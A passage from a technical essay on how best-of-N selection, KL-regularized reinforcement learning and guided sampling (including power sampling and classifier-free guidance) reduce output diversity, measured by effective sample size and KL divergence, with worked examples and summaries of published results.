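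The same loss of diversity can come with very different changes in accuracy. In these experiments, best-of-256 raised the accuracy of Gemma-2-2B by 23.7 percentage points with the better of the two reward models, but lowered that of Qwen3.5-4B by 1.5 points with the weaker one. The ESS fraction measures how strongly the method selects, but whether that selection is useful depends on the reward model.

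### Soft best-of-N

One way to reduce the loss is to choose less strictly among the N draws. Soft best-of-N picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(r/β), where r is its reward. A very small β gives ordinary best-of-N, and a very large β gives a random candidate, which amounts to sampling from p. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove a bound for rewards between 0 and R. They write β for the reciprocal of the quantity used here. In the present notation the bound is

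KL(q‖p) ≤ log( N / (1 + (N − 1) × exp(−R/β)) ).

For N = 16 and β = R, the bound is 0.90 nats. As β goes to zero, it rises to log N, or 2.77 nats. The exact value for ordinary best-of-N without ties is 1.84 nats, so the bound is loose when β is near zero.

A short argument extends it to ESS. A candidate competes with N − 1 others, and each of them has at least exp(−R/β) times its chance of being picked. Its own chance is then at most 1/(1 + (N − 1) × exp(−R/β)), and its weight is at most N times that. Since E_p[w²] cannot exceed the largest weight, the ESS fraction is at least

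(1 + (N − 1) × exp(−R/β)) / N.

With N = 16 and β = R, at least 41 percent of p survives in this sense, compared with 12 percent for ordinary best-of-16. The guarantee never falls below exp(−R/β), however many draws are taken. With unlimited draws, soft best-of-N becomes the exponential tilt, which is also the target of KL-regularized reinforcement learning.

Aminian and colleagues tested soft best-of-N on a small model, Olmo-2 1B, with another language model judging true quality. With a weak reward model, the quality of ordinary best-of-N's outputs fell at large N, and soft best-of-N reduced the decline. In their theory, ordinary best-of-N is the better choice when the reward model is accurate.

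### Coverage and the dispute over best-of-N

Papers on best-of-N often use the reciprocal of the ESS fraction under another name. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines the coverage coefficient of a policy π as the average of π(y)/p(y) over answers drawn from π. This equals E_p[w²], so a coefficient of 100 means an ESS fraction of 0.01. The paper defines chi-squared divergence as half the usual value, but that factor does not affect the coefficient.

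They apply the coefficient to a target policy whose quality one wants to match. A high value means that good answers are hard to find in the reference policy p. The best-of-N distribution has its own coefficient, which is N²/(2N − 1) when there are no ties, but they do not need it for their argument.

Their question is how far the true reward of the returned answer falls short of the target policy's. Let C be the target's coverage coefficient, R the largest possible reward, and ε the root-mean-square error of the reward model on answers from p. If N is large enough compared with C, the shortfall of best-of-N is at most a constant times

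R × C × log(R/ε)/N + √N × ε.

The first term shrinks as N grows because more draws make it more likely that a good answer is among the candidates, while the second grows because more draws also produce rare answers that the reward model overrates. At the best N, the shortfall scales as ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot do better in general, even when C is small, whereas the best possible method achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. Ignoring constants, if ε is 0.001, the shortfall is 0.01 for best-of-N and 0.001 for the best possible method.

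Best-of-N does nearly as well as possible if the target's largest and average weights are both small, which means that the order-∞ and order-2 fractions from the previous section are both high. When answers are either right or wrong, an ideal target is a hard filter that keeps all the right answers in their original proportions. The two fractions are then equal, so best-of-N has no disadvantage.

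For other cases Huang and colleagues propose a method that maximizes the average reward minus β times their chi-squared divergence. Since the usual chi-squared divergence is 1/(ESS fraction) − 1, the method in effect penalizes lost effective sample size. The optimal weight for a response with reward r is zero below a cutoff λ and (r − λ)/β above it. They approximate this policy by drawing candidates and accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. On GSM8K with the model Phi-3-Mini and a weak reward model, best-of-8192 lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent and the new method raised it by 0.9 percent. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and the new method by 12.4 percent. Many of the differences across their tasks were within the margin of error.

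*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) is more favorable to best-of-N than the earlier paper, which Block also co-wrote. They argue that nobody observes a true numerical reward for a poem or a conversation, only which of two answers people prefer. They therefore measure success by the win rate, the chance of beating a fresh draw from p, and measure the reward model's error by how often it picks the wrong winner between two draws from p. By this standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier negative result relied on rare answers with extreme rewards, which have little effect on a win rate. Sriraman and Block also construct cases in which the chi-squared method's shortfall from the target's win rate is any chosen multiple of their own method's shortfall.

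The win rate seems the more natural measure when comparisons are the only evidence, but it ignores how much better one answer is than another. A rare, disastrous answer can do serious harm while having only a small effect on the win rate. According to both papers, best-of-N gets worse when N is too large.

Sriraman and Block's remedy draws N answers and returns one at random from the highest-scoring 1/M. For large N this is a hard filter, with an ESS fraction of 1/M at every order. With M = 16, a developer could draw 1,600 answers and choose at random among the best 100. Drawing more would locate the cutoff more precisely without removing any more of p, whereas in ordinary best-of-N every extra draw narrows the output.

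For a given loss of diversity, the competing methods have similar win rates. Suppose the reward model makes no mistakes and each method has the ESS fraction of best-of-16, which is 0.121. Best-of-16 wins 94.1 percent of comparisons with a fresh draw from p, by the formula N/(N + 1). A hard filter with the same fraction wins 93.9 percent, by Sriraman and Block's formula 1 − 1/(2M). The highest win rate any method can reach at this ESS fraction is 94.6 percent, achieved by weights that rise linearly with an answer's quantile above a cutoff. If the reward model is accurate, changing the selection rule therefore recovers almost none of the lost diversity at the same win rate.

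## How much diversity does KL-regularized reinforcement learning remove?

The share of p that KL-regularized reinforcement learning removes depends on β and on how widely rewards vary among p's answers. If training reaches its optimum, we can calculate this share from the exponential tilt. No single formula covers every reward model, because the size of each reward matters as well as its rank. Best-of-N, for a given N, removes the same share whatever the reward model, as long as scores rarely tie.

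### Why the optimum is an exponential tilt

Training aims for the q that maximizes

J(q) = E_q[r(y)] − β × KL(q‖p).

Let q*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = E_p[exp(r/β)] makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(q*(y)/p(y)) + β log Z. When we substitute this into the objective, p cancels:

J(q) = β log Z − β × KL(q‖q*).

The first term does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so q* is the only optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same identity and also shows that a policy's objective falls below the maximum by β times its KL divergence from q*. At β = 0.05, a policy 2 nats from q* is only 0.1 below the maximum, so when β is small, getting the proportions right improves the objective very little.

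Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy p is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence for each answer, and q* is the posterior. For example, let r(y) be the logarithm of the probability that a judge accepts y. At β = 1, q* is the distribution of p's answers given that the judge accepts. At β = 0.1, exp(r/β) is the acceptance probability raised to the tenth power, so q* is the distribution of p's answers given that ten such judges, deciding independently, all accept. If one judge accepts an answer 90 percent of the time, all ten accept it only 35 percent of the time. Lowering β therefore counts the same evidence more times.

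Korbak and colleagues add that training with no penalty would collapse onto the highest-scoring answers even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. They also distinguish between choosing a bad target distribution and failing to reach a good one in training. Either failure can reduce diversity.

### Rewards that follow a bell curve

Suppose the rewards of p's answers follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let x = (r − μ)/σ be an answer's reward in standard deviations from the mean, and let t = σ/β. The average of exp(tx) over a standard bell curve is exp(t²/2), so the importance weight is

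w = exp(tx − t²/2).

Multiplying the bell curve by this weight moves it up by t standard deviations and leaves its width unchanged. The average reward rises by σt, and the standard definitions give

KL(q‖p) = E_q[tx − t²/2] = t² − t²/2 = t²/2,

E_p[w²] = exp(−t²) × E_p[exp(2tx)] = exp(−t²) × exp(2t²) = exp(t²).

The ESS fraction is therefore exp(−t²), or exp(−2KL).

| t = σ/β | Reward gain | KL (nats) | exp(−KL) | ESS fraction (order 2) |
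|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5σ | 0.125 | 0.882 | 0.779 |
| 1 | σ | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 2σ | 2 | 0.135 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 3σ | 4.5 | 0.011 | 0.0001 |

In KL-regularized reinforcement learning, the ESS fraction is the square of exp(−KL), so the ratio between the two grows as optimization gets stronger, whereas for best-of-N they never differ by much. Doubling the gain in reward takes four times the KL divergence and reduces the ESS fraction to its fourth power.

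The reward gain can also be written as σ√(2KL). Mroueh and Nitsure prove in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) that no policy can gain more than this if the reward is sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation σ. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) discusses when the bound is exact, as it is for bell-curve rewards. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, reward rose roughly in proportion to √KL during training. Korbak and colleagues said their Bayesian view did not yet account for this finding, and the square root in the formula may explain it. The match is only suggestive, because the formula applies to optimal policies at different values of β, while Bai and colleagues tracked a policy through training.

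### Comparison with best-of-16

Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.835 nats. An exponential tilt of normally distributed rewards reaches the same divergence at t = 1.92. The ESS fraction is 0.025 for the tilt and 0.121 for best-of-16, so by this measure the tilt removes far more of p at the same KL divergence.

The difference comes from rare answers with very high reward. Best-of-16 caps an answer's weight at 16, while the tilt has no cap. Both methods give an answer at the 99th percentile of reward a weight of about 14. An answer that only one in a thousand outscores gets a weight of about 16 under best-of-16 and 59 under the tilt. If only one in a million outscores it, its weight under the tilt is about 1,400. Half of the tilt's E_p[w²] comes from answers more than 3.8 standard deviations above the mean reward, which p produces about once in 16,000 draws.

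The tilt preserves ordinary answers much better than best-of-16 does. The median answer keeps 16 percent of its probability under the tilt, compared with 0.05 percent under best-of-16. Answers with below-median rewards make up 2.8 percent of the tilt's output and 0.0015 percent of best-of-16's. A person whose favorite answers get mediocre scores would be better off with the tilt, even though its ESS fraction is lower.

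Which method seems more efficient also depends on whether we compare them at equal KL divergence or equal effective sample size (ESS). At equal KL divergence, the tilt raises the average reward by 1.92σ and best-of-16 raises it by 1.77σ. A tilt with the same ESS fraction as best-of-16 raises it by only 1.45σ. The exponential tilt gives the highest average reward possible for a given KL divergence, but not for a given ESS.

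A developer can in principle predict the loss before any training. Substituting the tilt into the definition gives

ESS fraction = (E_p[exp(r/β)])² / E_p[exp(2r/β)],

which requires only reward scores for answers from the reference policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* derives a similar result for the reward gain. At small β the prediction tends to be too high, because a sample of ordinary size misses the rare answers with the largest weights.

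### How the tail of the reward distribution changes the result

The square relation between the ESS fraction and exp(−KL) is specific to the bell curve. The table compares policies that all have a KL divergence of 1.835 nats, so exp(−KL) is 0.160 for each.

| Policy | Largest weight | ESS fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16, any rewards without ties | 16 | 0.121 |
| Tilt, rewards spread evenly over a range | 17 | 0.117 |
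| Tilt, bell-curve rewards | unlimited | 0.025 |
| Tilt, rewards with an exponential tail | unlimited | 0 |

With evenly spread rewards, the tilt is nearly the same as best-of-N, with N about equal to the range of the rewards divided by β. If the rewards instead follow an exponential distribution with mean m, each further step up in reward makes answers rarer by the same factor. E_p[w²] then becomes infinite once β falls to 2m, which makes the ESS fraction zero. The KL divergence at that point is only 0.31 nats. A real model's ESS fraction cannot be exactly zero, but it would depend on the few highest-scoring answers the model can produce.

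Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied how the tails of a reward model's error distribution affect quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high rewards despite the KL penalty while being no more useful than the reference policy. They measured the tails of several reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. This is reassuring about quality but does not determine how much diversity survives, because the usual definition of a light tail includes exponential tails.

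Pass/fail rewards have no tail. As β shrinks, the tilt approaches a hard filter, and the ESS fraction falls toward a floor equal to the share of p's answers that pass. Best-of-N with a verifier has the same floor.

### When the optimum itself is narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that low diversity after training is often what the objective asks for. Mode collapse means that a model produces only one or a few of the good kinds of answer available to it. Their argument starts from the ratio of two answers' probabilities under the tilt, in which Z cancels:

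log(q*(y₁)/q*(y₂)) = log(p(y₁)/p(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

The ratio between two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a commonly used value, the one with the higher reward becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely. A reward model could easily give two equally good answers scores that differ by 0.1.

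*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to conclude the opposite, that the policy cannot collapse, because exp(r/β) is never zero and so every answer that p can produce keeps some probability. This is correct for the order-0 fraction, but an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never be sampled in practice.

If two answers have equal rewards, the last term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under p. Suppose p gives one correct answer 15 percent of the time, another correct answer 1 percent, and wrong answers otherwise. With a pass/fail reward and a very small β, the optimal policy gives the first answer 94 percent of the time and the second 6 percent. No choice of β makes the two answers equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity, but the ESS fraction does not measure the imbalance because it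 was already in the reference policy. The fraction is 0.16 here, and it would also be 0.16 if the two correct answers had started at 8 percent each.

When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely. In one simulation, the more common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and the rarer one has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two become equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13, and the higher-reward answer is more likely only when β is below that value. As β decreases, diversity between these two answers rises until β reaches that value and then falls, while the policy moves steadily further from p.

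A natural suggestion is to reverse the penalty and use KL(p‖q), often called forward KL, which grows without limit as q abandons an answer that p produces. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum then becomes

q(y) = β × p(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Answers with equal rewards again keep their original ratio, and a small β again concentrates the policy on the highest reward. The decline is much gentler, though. For the two equally likely answers whose rewards differ by 0.1, at β = 0.001, the worse one keeps a probability of about 0.5 percent. Forward KL therefore does not prevent concentration, but it leaves rare answers within reach of sampling. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports worse results with forward KL when training a small model on math, and suggests that it keeps more randomness than math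 problems call for.

GX-Chen and colleagues also tested their theory on a language model, Qwen2.5-3B. They asked it to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the model had favored before training. When they changed the reward to make good answers equally likely, many runs kept both numbers.

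The experiment shows that collapse is common, but the theory of the optimum explains only part of it. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so it would be a complete collapse only if the reference policy almost never produced 2. The runs that did not settle on 1 are even harder to explain, because at the optimum the initially less likely of two equally rewarded answers remains less likely. Something in the training process must have moved those policies away from the optimum.

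### How developers set the KL budget

A developer can fix β and accept whatever KL divergence results, or choose a target divergence and adjust β to reach it. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of an online course on post-training, describes how the first paper to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models did the latter. After each step, a controller computes the relative error, limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and updates the penalty:

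e = (KL − KL_target)/KL_target, β_new = β × (1 + 0.1 × e).

If the divergence is 50 percent above the target, the error is clipped to 0.2 and β rises by 2 percent. At that rate, β doubles in about 35 steps. Runs with different random seeds end up with about the same divergence, which makes them easier to compare.

Choosing between a fixed β and a target divergence matters for diversity because the effect of a fixed β depends on the scale of the rewards. In the bell-curve case, the ESS fraction depends on σ/β, so doubling the scale of the rewards at the same β can lower it from 0.37 to 0.018. A target of K nats gives an ESS fraction of exp(−2K) at any scale. But the target usually applies to an average over prompts, and prompts with widely varying rewards account for most of the divergence. If rewards vary three times as much on one prompt as on another and the average divergence is 1 nat,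 then at the optimum the divergence is 1.8 nats on the first prompt and 0.2 on the second. The ESS fractions are 0.027 and 0.67.

Stopping training early also limits the divergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence. The penalty may produce a higher reward-model score for the same divergence, but without improving true quality.

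According to Lambert, developers have since moved to a small fixed β or to no KL penalty at all. The training library open-instruct uses β = 0.05. Several recent recipes for models that use tools, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop the penalty. The TMax recipe omits it because even a small penalty lowered the reward, although the penalty also made collapses less severe. Lambert attributes the trend partly to verifiable rewards, such as those from checking a math answer, which are harder to exploit than a reward model. In research experiments, GX-Chen and colleagues used β values from 0.001 to 0.1, and Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, used values from 0.005 to 1.

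These values of β are hard to translate into lost diversity. If a reward model's scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the optimum at β = 0.05 would lie 200 nats from p, with an ESS fraction of exp(−400). A developer who stops training long before that point keeps more of p than the optimum would, but how much more can't be calculated from β alone.

### Why training can miss the optimum

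The code may not implement the stated penalty. Nobody can sum over all possible answers, so developers estimate the KL divergence from samples. Shah and colleagues show that an estimate can be correct on average while its gradient, which determines how the model changes, is wrong. The simplest estimate is log(q(y)/p(y)) for a sampled answer. Subtracting it from the reward gives the correct gradient. Adding it to the training loss instead gives a gradient that averages zero whatever the value of β, so the penalty contributes only noise. GRPO, a popular algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt, commonly puts a different estimate in the loss. That estimate has the gradient of a forward KL penalty on each token, so training no longer targets the exponential tilt.

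These choices affect results. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems at β = 0.05 and compared the correct version with the one common in GRPO. The correct version scored 6 percent higher on math tests and 19 percent higher on science questions, in relative terms. They did not set out to measure diversity, but their analysis means that models from two papers reporting the same β may have been trained toward different distributions.

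A second reason lies in the path that training takes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a policy that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and follows the gradient of its average reward, with no penalty. For outcomes i and j they derive

d/dt log(qᵢ/qⱼ) = qᵢaᵢ − qⱼaⱼ,

where qᵢ is the current probability of outcome i and aᵢ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average reward. The probabilities appear on the right because the policy learns about an outcome only when it samples it. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one grows faster. A better answer can even lose ground at first. If a policy gives an answer with reward 0.8 with probability 0.6, one with reward 1 with probability 0.1, and a worthless one otherwise, the right-hand side favors the answer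 with reward 0.8 by about three to one.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30 percent of the time, another correct answer 20 percent, and a wrong answer 50 percent. With a pass/fail reward and a very small β, the exponential tilt keeps the split between the two correct answers at 60–40. Solving the equation from Sinha and colleagues gives a split of 83–17 when the policy is correct 99 percent of the time, and 93–7 at 99.9 percent. The ESS fraction is 0.50 for the tilt, compared with 0.42 at 99 percent and 0.35 at 99.9 percent.

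Sinha and colleagues describe the divergence as exponential and collapse as inevitable. In this example the less common answer does eventually vanish, but its decline keeps slowing because the advantages shrink as the average reward approaches 1. Their equation also gives each outcome its own adjustable parameter, whereas a neural network's parameters affect many answers.

A KL penalty changes the objective so that, with exact gradients, training again settles at the exponential tilt, but the correction can be very weak. If the odds between two equally good answers have doubled since the start of training, the penalty favors the answer that has become relatively less likely by β × log 2. At β = 0.001 that is 0.0007, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and sampling noise can easily hide it. This could explain why GX-Chen and colleagues saw runs collapse even though the optimum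 of their objective keeps both numbers.

Lambert, however, cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach ones close to the original model in KL divergence. In the example above, the closest policy that is always correct is the 60–40 split, at 0.69 nats, while complete collapse onto the more common answer is at 1.20 nats. Lambert is comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, so the two findings are compatible if reinforcement learning stays closer to p than fine-tuning does but doesn't reach the closest policy.

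Sinha and colleagues propose a correction called inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. Common outcomes then no longer get larger updates because they are common. In their simplified setting, the policy settles at probabilities proportional to the rewards, so two equally good answers end up equally likely whatever their starting ratio. This target does not depend on the reference policy, so the result could be diverse and still have a low ESS fraction relative to p.

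On HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles that each have many valid solutions, this change to GRPO increased the share of valid solutions that the trained Gemma-3 4B model found in repeated sampling. The share rose from 16 to 44 percent on causal graphs, from 32 to 90 percent on three-dimensional structures and from 10 to 61 percent on logical expressions. Ordinary GRPO also had a KL penalty in these tests, so the penalty alone did not keep the model producing these solutions.

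The method estimates each outcome's probability by counting how often it occurs in a small group of samples. This works when answers repeat, as in puzzles with a limited set of solutions. In a group of 16 essays, every essay is different, so each has an estimated probability of 1/16. The scaling then multiplies all the rewards by the same number and doesn't protect the rarer views. To apply the method to open-ended text, someone would first have to decide which answers count as the same.

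## How much diversity does guided sampling remove?

Guided sampling steers a model during generation, for example after every few tokens or at each denoising step, without changing the model's parameters. Best-of-N instead chooses among complete answers. How much of p survives depends on the distribution the guidance targets and on how closely the sampler matches it. Step-by-step guidance often misses its target, sometimes by a wide margin.

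### Propose, weight, resample

Sequential Monte Carlo writes K partial answers, called particles, side by side. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Emara, Barba da Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes three operations. The sampler extends every particle with tokens from a proposal model, then multiplies each particle's weight by a factor that corrects for the difference between the proposal and the target. If the weights have become too uneven, it resamples by drawing K particles from the current ones with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and making all the weights equal. Resampling copies promising particles and drops poor ones. The paper uses the method to speed up a large model by drafting with a small one, but the same procedure can steer a model toward a reward.

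For reward guidance, the usual target is the exponential tilt. Since a reward applies to a complete answer, the sampler needs to predict how a partial answer will turn out. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, define the value of a partial answer x as

v(x) = log E_p[exp(r(y)/β) | x],

where the average runs over the ways p might complete x. If each step's probability is multiplied by the exponential of the change in v, the changes add up to r(y)/β minus a constant, so complete answers follow the tilt exactly. With a pass/fail reward and a very small β, a partial answer that leads to a pass half the time gets ten times the weight of one that does so 5 percent of the time. In practice a developer has to train a network to estimate v, and its errors shift the target.

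### A running ESS is not the surviving fraction

After each round, the sampler computes an ESS from the current K weights and resamples if the ESS is below a threshold. This running ESS describes only the current batch, and resampling resets it to K. The ESS fraction of the target, 1/E_p[w²], measures how far the target is from p and does not depend on K or the threshold.

The running ESS can stay high even when the target keeps very little of p. Suppose 64 particles go through 20 independent rounds, each with an ESS fraction of 0.7, and the sampler resamples after every round. The running ESS never falls much below 45, but the target keeps only 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08 percent, of p.

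The target's ESS fraction affects how many particles the sampler needs. Emara and colleagues prove an error bound for a single round. When the proposal is p, this bound is inversely proportional to the number of particles K times the ESS fraction, as in ordinary importance sampling. A target with an ESS fraction a hundredth as large therefore needs a hundred times as many particles for the same guarantee. The proof does not cover multiple rounds, in which copying makes the particles depend on one another.

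### Many outputs from one ancestor

The chance that two new particles are copies of the same old one is 1/ESS. If the running ESS is 8 at each of ten resamplings, and the resamplings are independent, two final particles have a (7/8)¹⁰, or 26 percent, chance of descending from different starting particles. Particles with a common ancestor share all the text written before they split, so every sample in a batch can have the same opening even if the target distribution allows many.

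This collapse reduces the variety within a batch, so a user who asks for ten alternatives from one run may get ten versions of the same answer. Copying does not in itself make q narrower if a developer returns one answer per run, as Emara and colleagues do, and runs the sampler afresh for each user.

Madhow and colleagues observed this with LLaDA-8B, a language model that starts from a fully masked text and fills in the tokens over many steps. They asked for a three-sentence story whose sentences begin with A, B and C, and gave a third of a point for each correct letter. Raising a setting labeled "ESS" increased the reward and reduced the number of unique 4-grams (sequences of four consecutive words or tokens) in the outputs. Their appendix defines this setting as the resampling threshold, so raising it triggers resampling more often, which means more copying. The result therefore doesn't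 imply that a higher effective sample size means less diversity.

Sampling exactly from the target would have preserved a good deal of variety. The unguided model wrote a perfect story 52 percent of the time and had an average reward of 0.77. At β = 0.1, the value used in this test, the exact tilt is nearly a hard filter for perfect stories, and the formula from the previous section gives an ESS fraction of about 0.54. The threshold does not change the target, so copying probably explains most of the lost 4-grams. Madhow and colleagues conclude that each run reliably yields only one usable answer, or a few at best. Their test demonstrates the mechanism, but it used one prompt, 32-token outputs and five runs per setting, which is too little to establish the typical size of the effect.

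Rejection sampling avoids common ancestors by generating each output separately. At every step it proposes a continuation, accepts it with a probability that rises with its value, and otherwise tries again. In the story task this took 12.6 times as much computation as unguided sampling. Madhow and colleagues propose a faster version that learns how high the values are likely to be from each partial answer. It took 1.6 times as much computation as unguided sampling, and its average reward was nearly the same as the exact version's, 0.917 compared with 0.923. Its rewards were closer to those of exact rejection sampling than sequential Monte Carlo's were at any setting they tried.

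### Small losses multiply over a long answer

Since the ESS fractions of independent tokens multiply, L tokens that each have a chi-squared divergence of χ² leave a fraction of

(1 + χ²)^(−L).

With a χ² divergence of 0.01 per token, 0.7 percent of the effective sample size remains after 500 tokens. The order-1 measure, exp(−KL), gives 8 percent, because the KL divergence is about half of χ² for small changes and adds up to about 2.5 nats over 500 tokens. The two measures are almost equal for a single token but differ by a factor of 12 for the whole answer.

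These figures measure diversity among strings, and more diversity may survive among meanings. The weight of a meaning is the average weight, under p, of all the strings that express it. Averaging makes weights more even, so the ESS fraction for meanings is never lower than the fraction for strings. If guidance changes only the choice between synonyms, the ESS fraction can be 100 percent for meanings even when it is 0.7 percent for strings.

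### Sharpening a model with a power of its own distribution

Power sampling raises the model's own probabilities to an exponent α above 1 and rescales them:

q(y) ∝ p(y)^α.

This is an exponential tilt with log p(y) as the reward and β = 1/(α − 1). Human preferences can affect it only through the training that produced p. It makes common outputs more common and rare ones rarer, but leaves a uniform distribution unchanged.

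A bell curve shows how dimension matters. Raising a standard bell curve to the power 4 halves its standard deviation, and

E_p[w²] = α/√(2α − 1) = 4/√7 ≈ 1.51,

so the ESS fraction is 0.66. With ten independent dimensions it is 0.66¹⁰, or 0.016. The order-1 fraction falls from 0.73 to 0.04. Each coordinate is still half as spread out as before, and someone who looked at one coordinate at a time would see no difference between the two cases.

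A chatbot's temperature setting raises the probability of each next token to the power 1/T and rescales at every step, whereas power sampling rescales once, over complete answers. Suppose an answer drawn from p starts with "Coffee" 60 percent of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely endings, and otherwise starts with "Tea", which has only one ending. Each coffee answer has probability 0.06 and the tea answer has 0.4. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers raises tea to 82 percent, because no single coffee answer is common, while squaring at each token lowers tea to 31 percent. The ESS fraction is 0.58 with whole-answer squaring and 0.97 with token-level squaring.

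*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) notes that exact sampling from the whole-answer version is intractable. Its method instead draws a pool of answers, weights them toward p(y)^(1/T), and selects a varied subset. The paper uses ESS diagnostics to check whether the pool represents the target. In one experiment, the pool came from p itself, so the ESS divided by the number of draws also estimates the surviving fraction. The experiment used Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and 50 open-ended prompts taken from web text. The table gives the median ESS per prompt.

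| Draws from p | Strongest sharpening tested | Exponent 1.22 (T = 0.82) | Exponent 0.82 (T = 1.22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 4.8 | 32.2 | 1.7 |

Even the mild exponent of 1.22 left about 1 percent of p when estimated from the smaller sample, and 0.4 percent when estimated from the larger one. The larger sample included more of the rare answers with very large weights, and the true fraction may be lower still. The last column uses an exponent below 1, which makes rare answers more likely. The ESS is again close to 1, although this q is more spread out than p.

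Much more diversity remained for database queries, where the prompt leaves less freedom. At the strongest sharpening tested on these queries, the median ESS was 3,079 of 20,000 draws, or 15 percent.

The paper reports other measures of diversity for ordinary token temperature. On the web-text prompts, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 reduced the average embedding distance between two answers by 17 percent and the share of distinct word pairs from 93 to 83 percent.

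### What classifier-free guidance aims for

At each step of noise removal, classifier-free guidance combines the image model's predictions with and without the prompt as

without prompt + g × (with prompt − without prompt),

where g is the guidance scale. At g = 1 this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt, which makes that setting the natural reference policy p. For larger g, the stated target is

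q(x) ∝ p(x) × P(prompt | x)^(g−1),

where P(prompt | x) is how strongly the image x suggests the prompt, according to the model. This too is an exponential tilt, with log P(prompt | x) as the reward and β = 1/(g − 1). A scale of 6.25 corresponds to β = 0.19.

The target suppresses images that suggest the prompt weakly, whether or not they are rare. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* describes the effect less exactly, as suppressing low-density modes, meaning the rarer kinds of image. Suppose that for the prompt "a dog", 80 percent of p's images are close-ups with P(prompt | x) = 0.9, and 20 percent show a small dog in a landscape, with P(prompt | x) = 0.6. At g = 6.25 the landscapes fall to 3 percent. If the close-ups had instead been the rarer kind, at 20 percent, they would have risen to 68 percent.

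### Why guidance misses its target

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, prove that two standard diffusion samplers, DDPM and DDIM, do not produce the stated target when combined with guidance. At each noise level, the guided prediction points toward a tilted version of the distribution of noisy images at that level. But adding noise blends neighboring images together, and tilting after this blending gives a different result from tilting before it. The tilted distributions at successive noise levels are therefore not noisier and cleaner versions of one another, so a sampler that moves from one level to the next does not end at the target. Token temperature does not produce the whole-answer power distribution for a similar reason, since rescaling at every step differs from rescaling once at the end.

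The error can go in either direction. *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (Metzer, Elad and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-dimensional example in which the sampler keeps images in a cluster that the target removes. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) cites a proof by Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues that the effect of guidance vanishes as the number of dimensions goes to infinity, leaving the ordinary distribution for the prompt. Real image models show a clear effect, so they are evidently not close to that limit. Feynman–Kac correctors do reach the stated target, but they weight and resample particles, which can bring back the problem of common ancestors.

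Metzer and colleagues measured the gap on DiT-XL/2, an image model trained on ImageNet's labeled photographs. They estimated KL(q‖p) from the difference between the model's two predictions. For zebras at g = 3, the guided images were at least 10.1 nats from p, while the ideal tilt matches the prompt equally well at 3.9 nats. In terms of exp(−KL), the sampler kept at most 1 part in 24,000 of p, while the ideal tilt would have kept 2 percent. At g = 5, the distances were at least 43 nats for the guided images and 11 nats for the ideal tilt.

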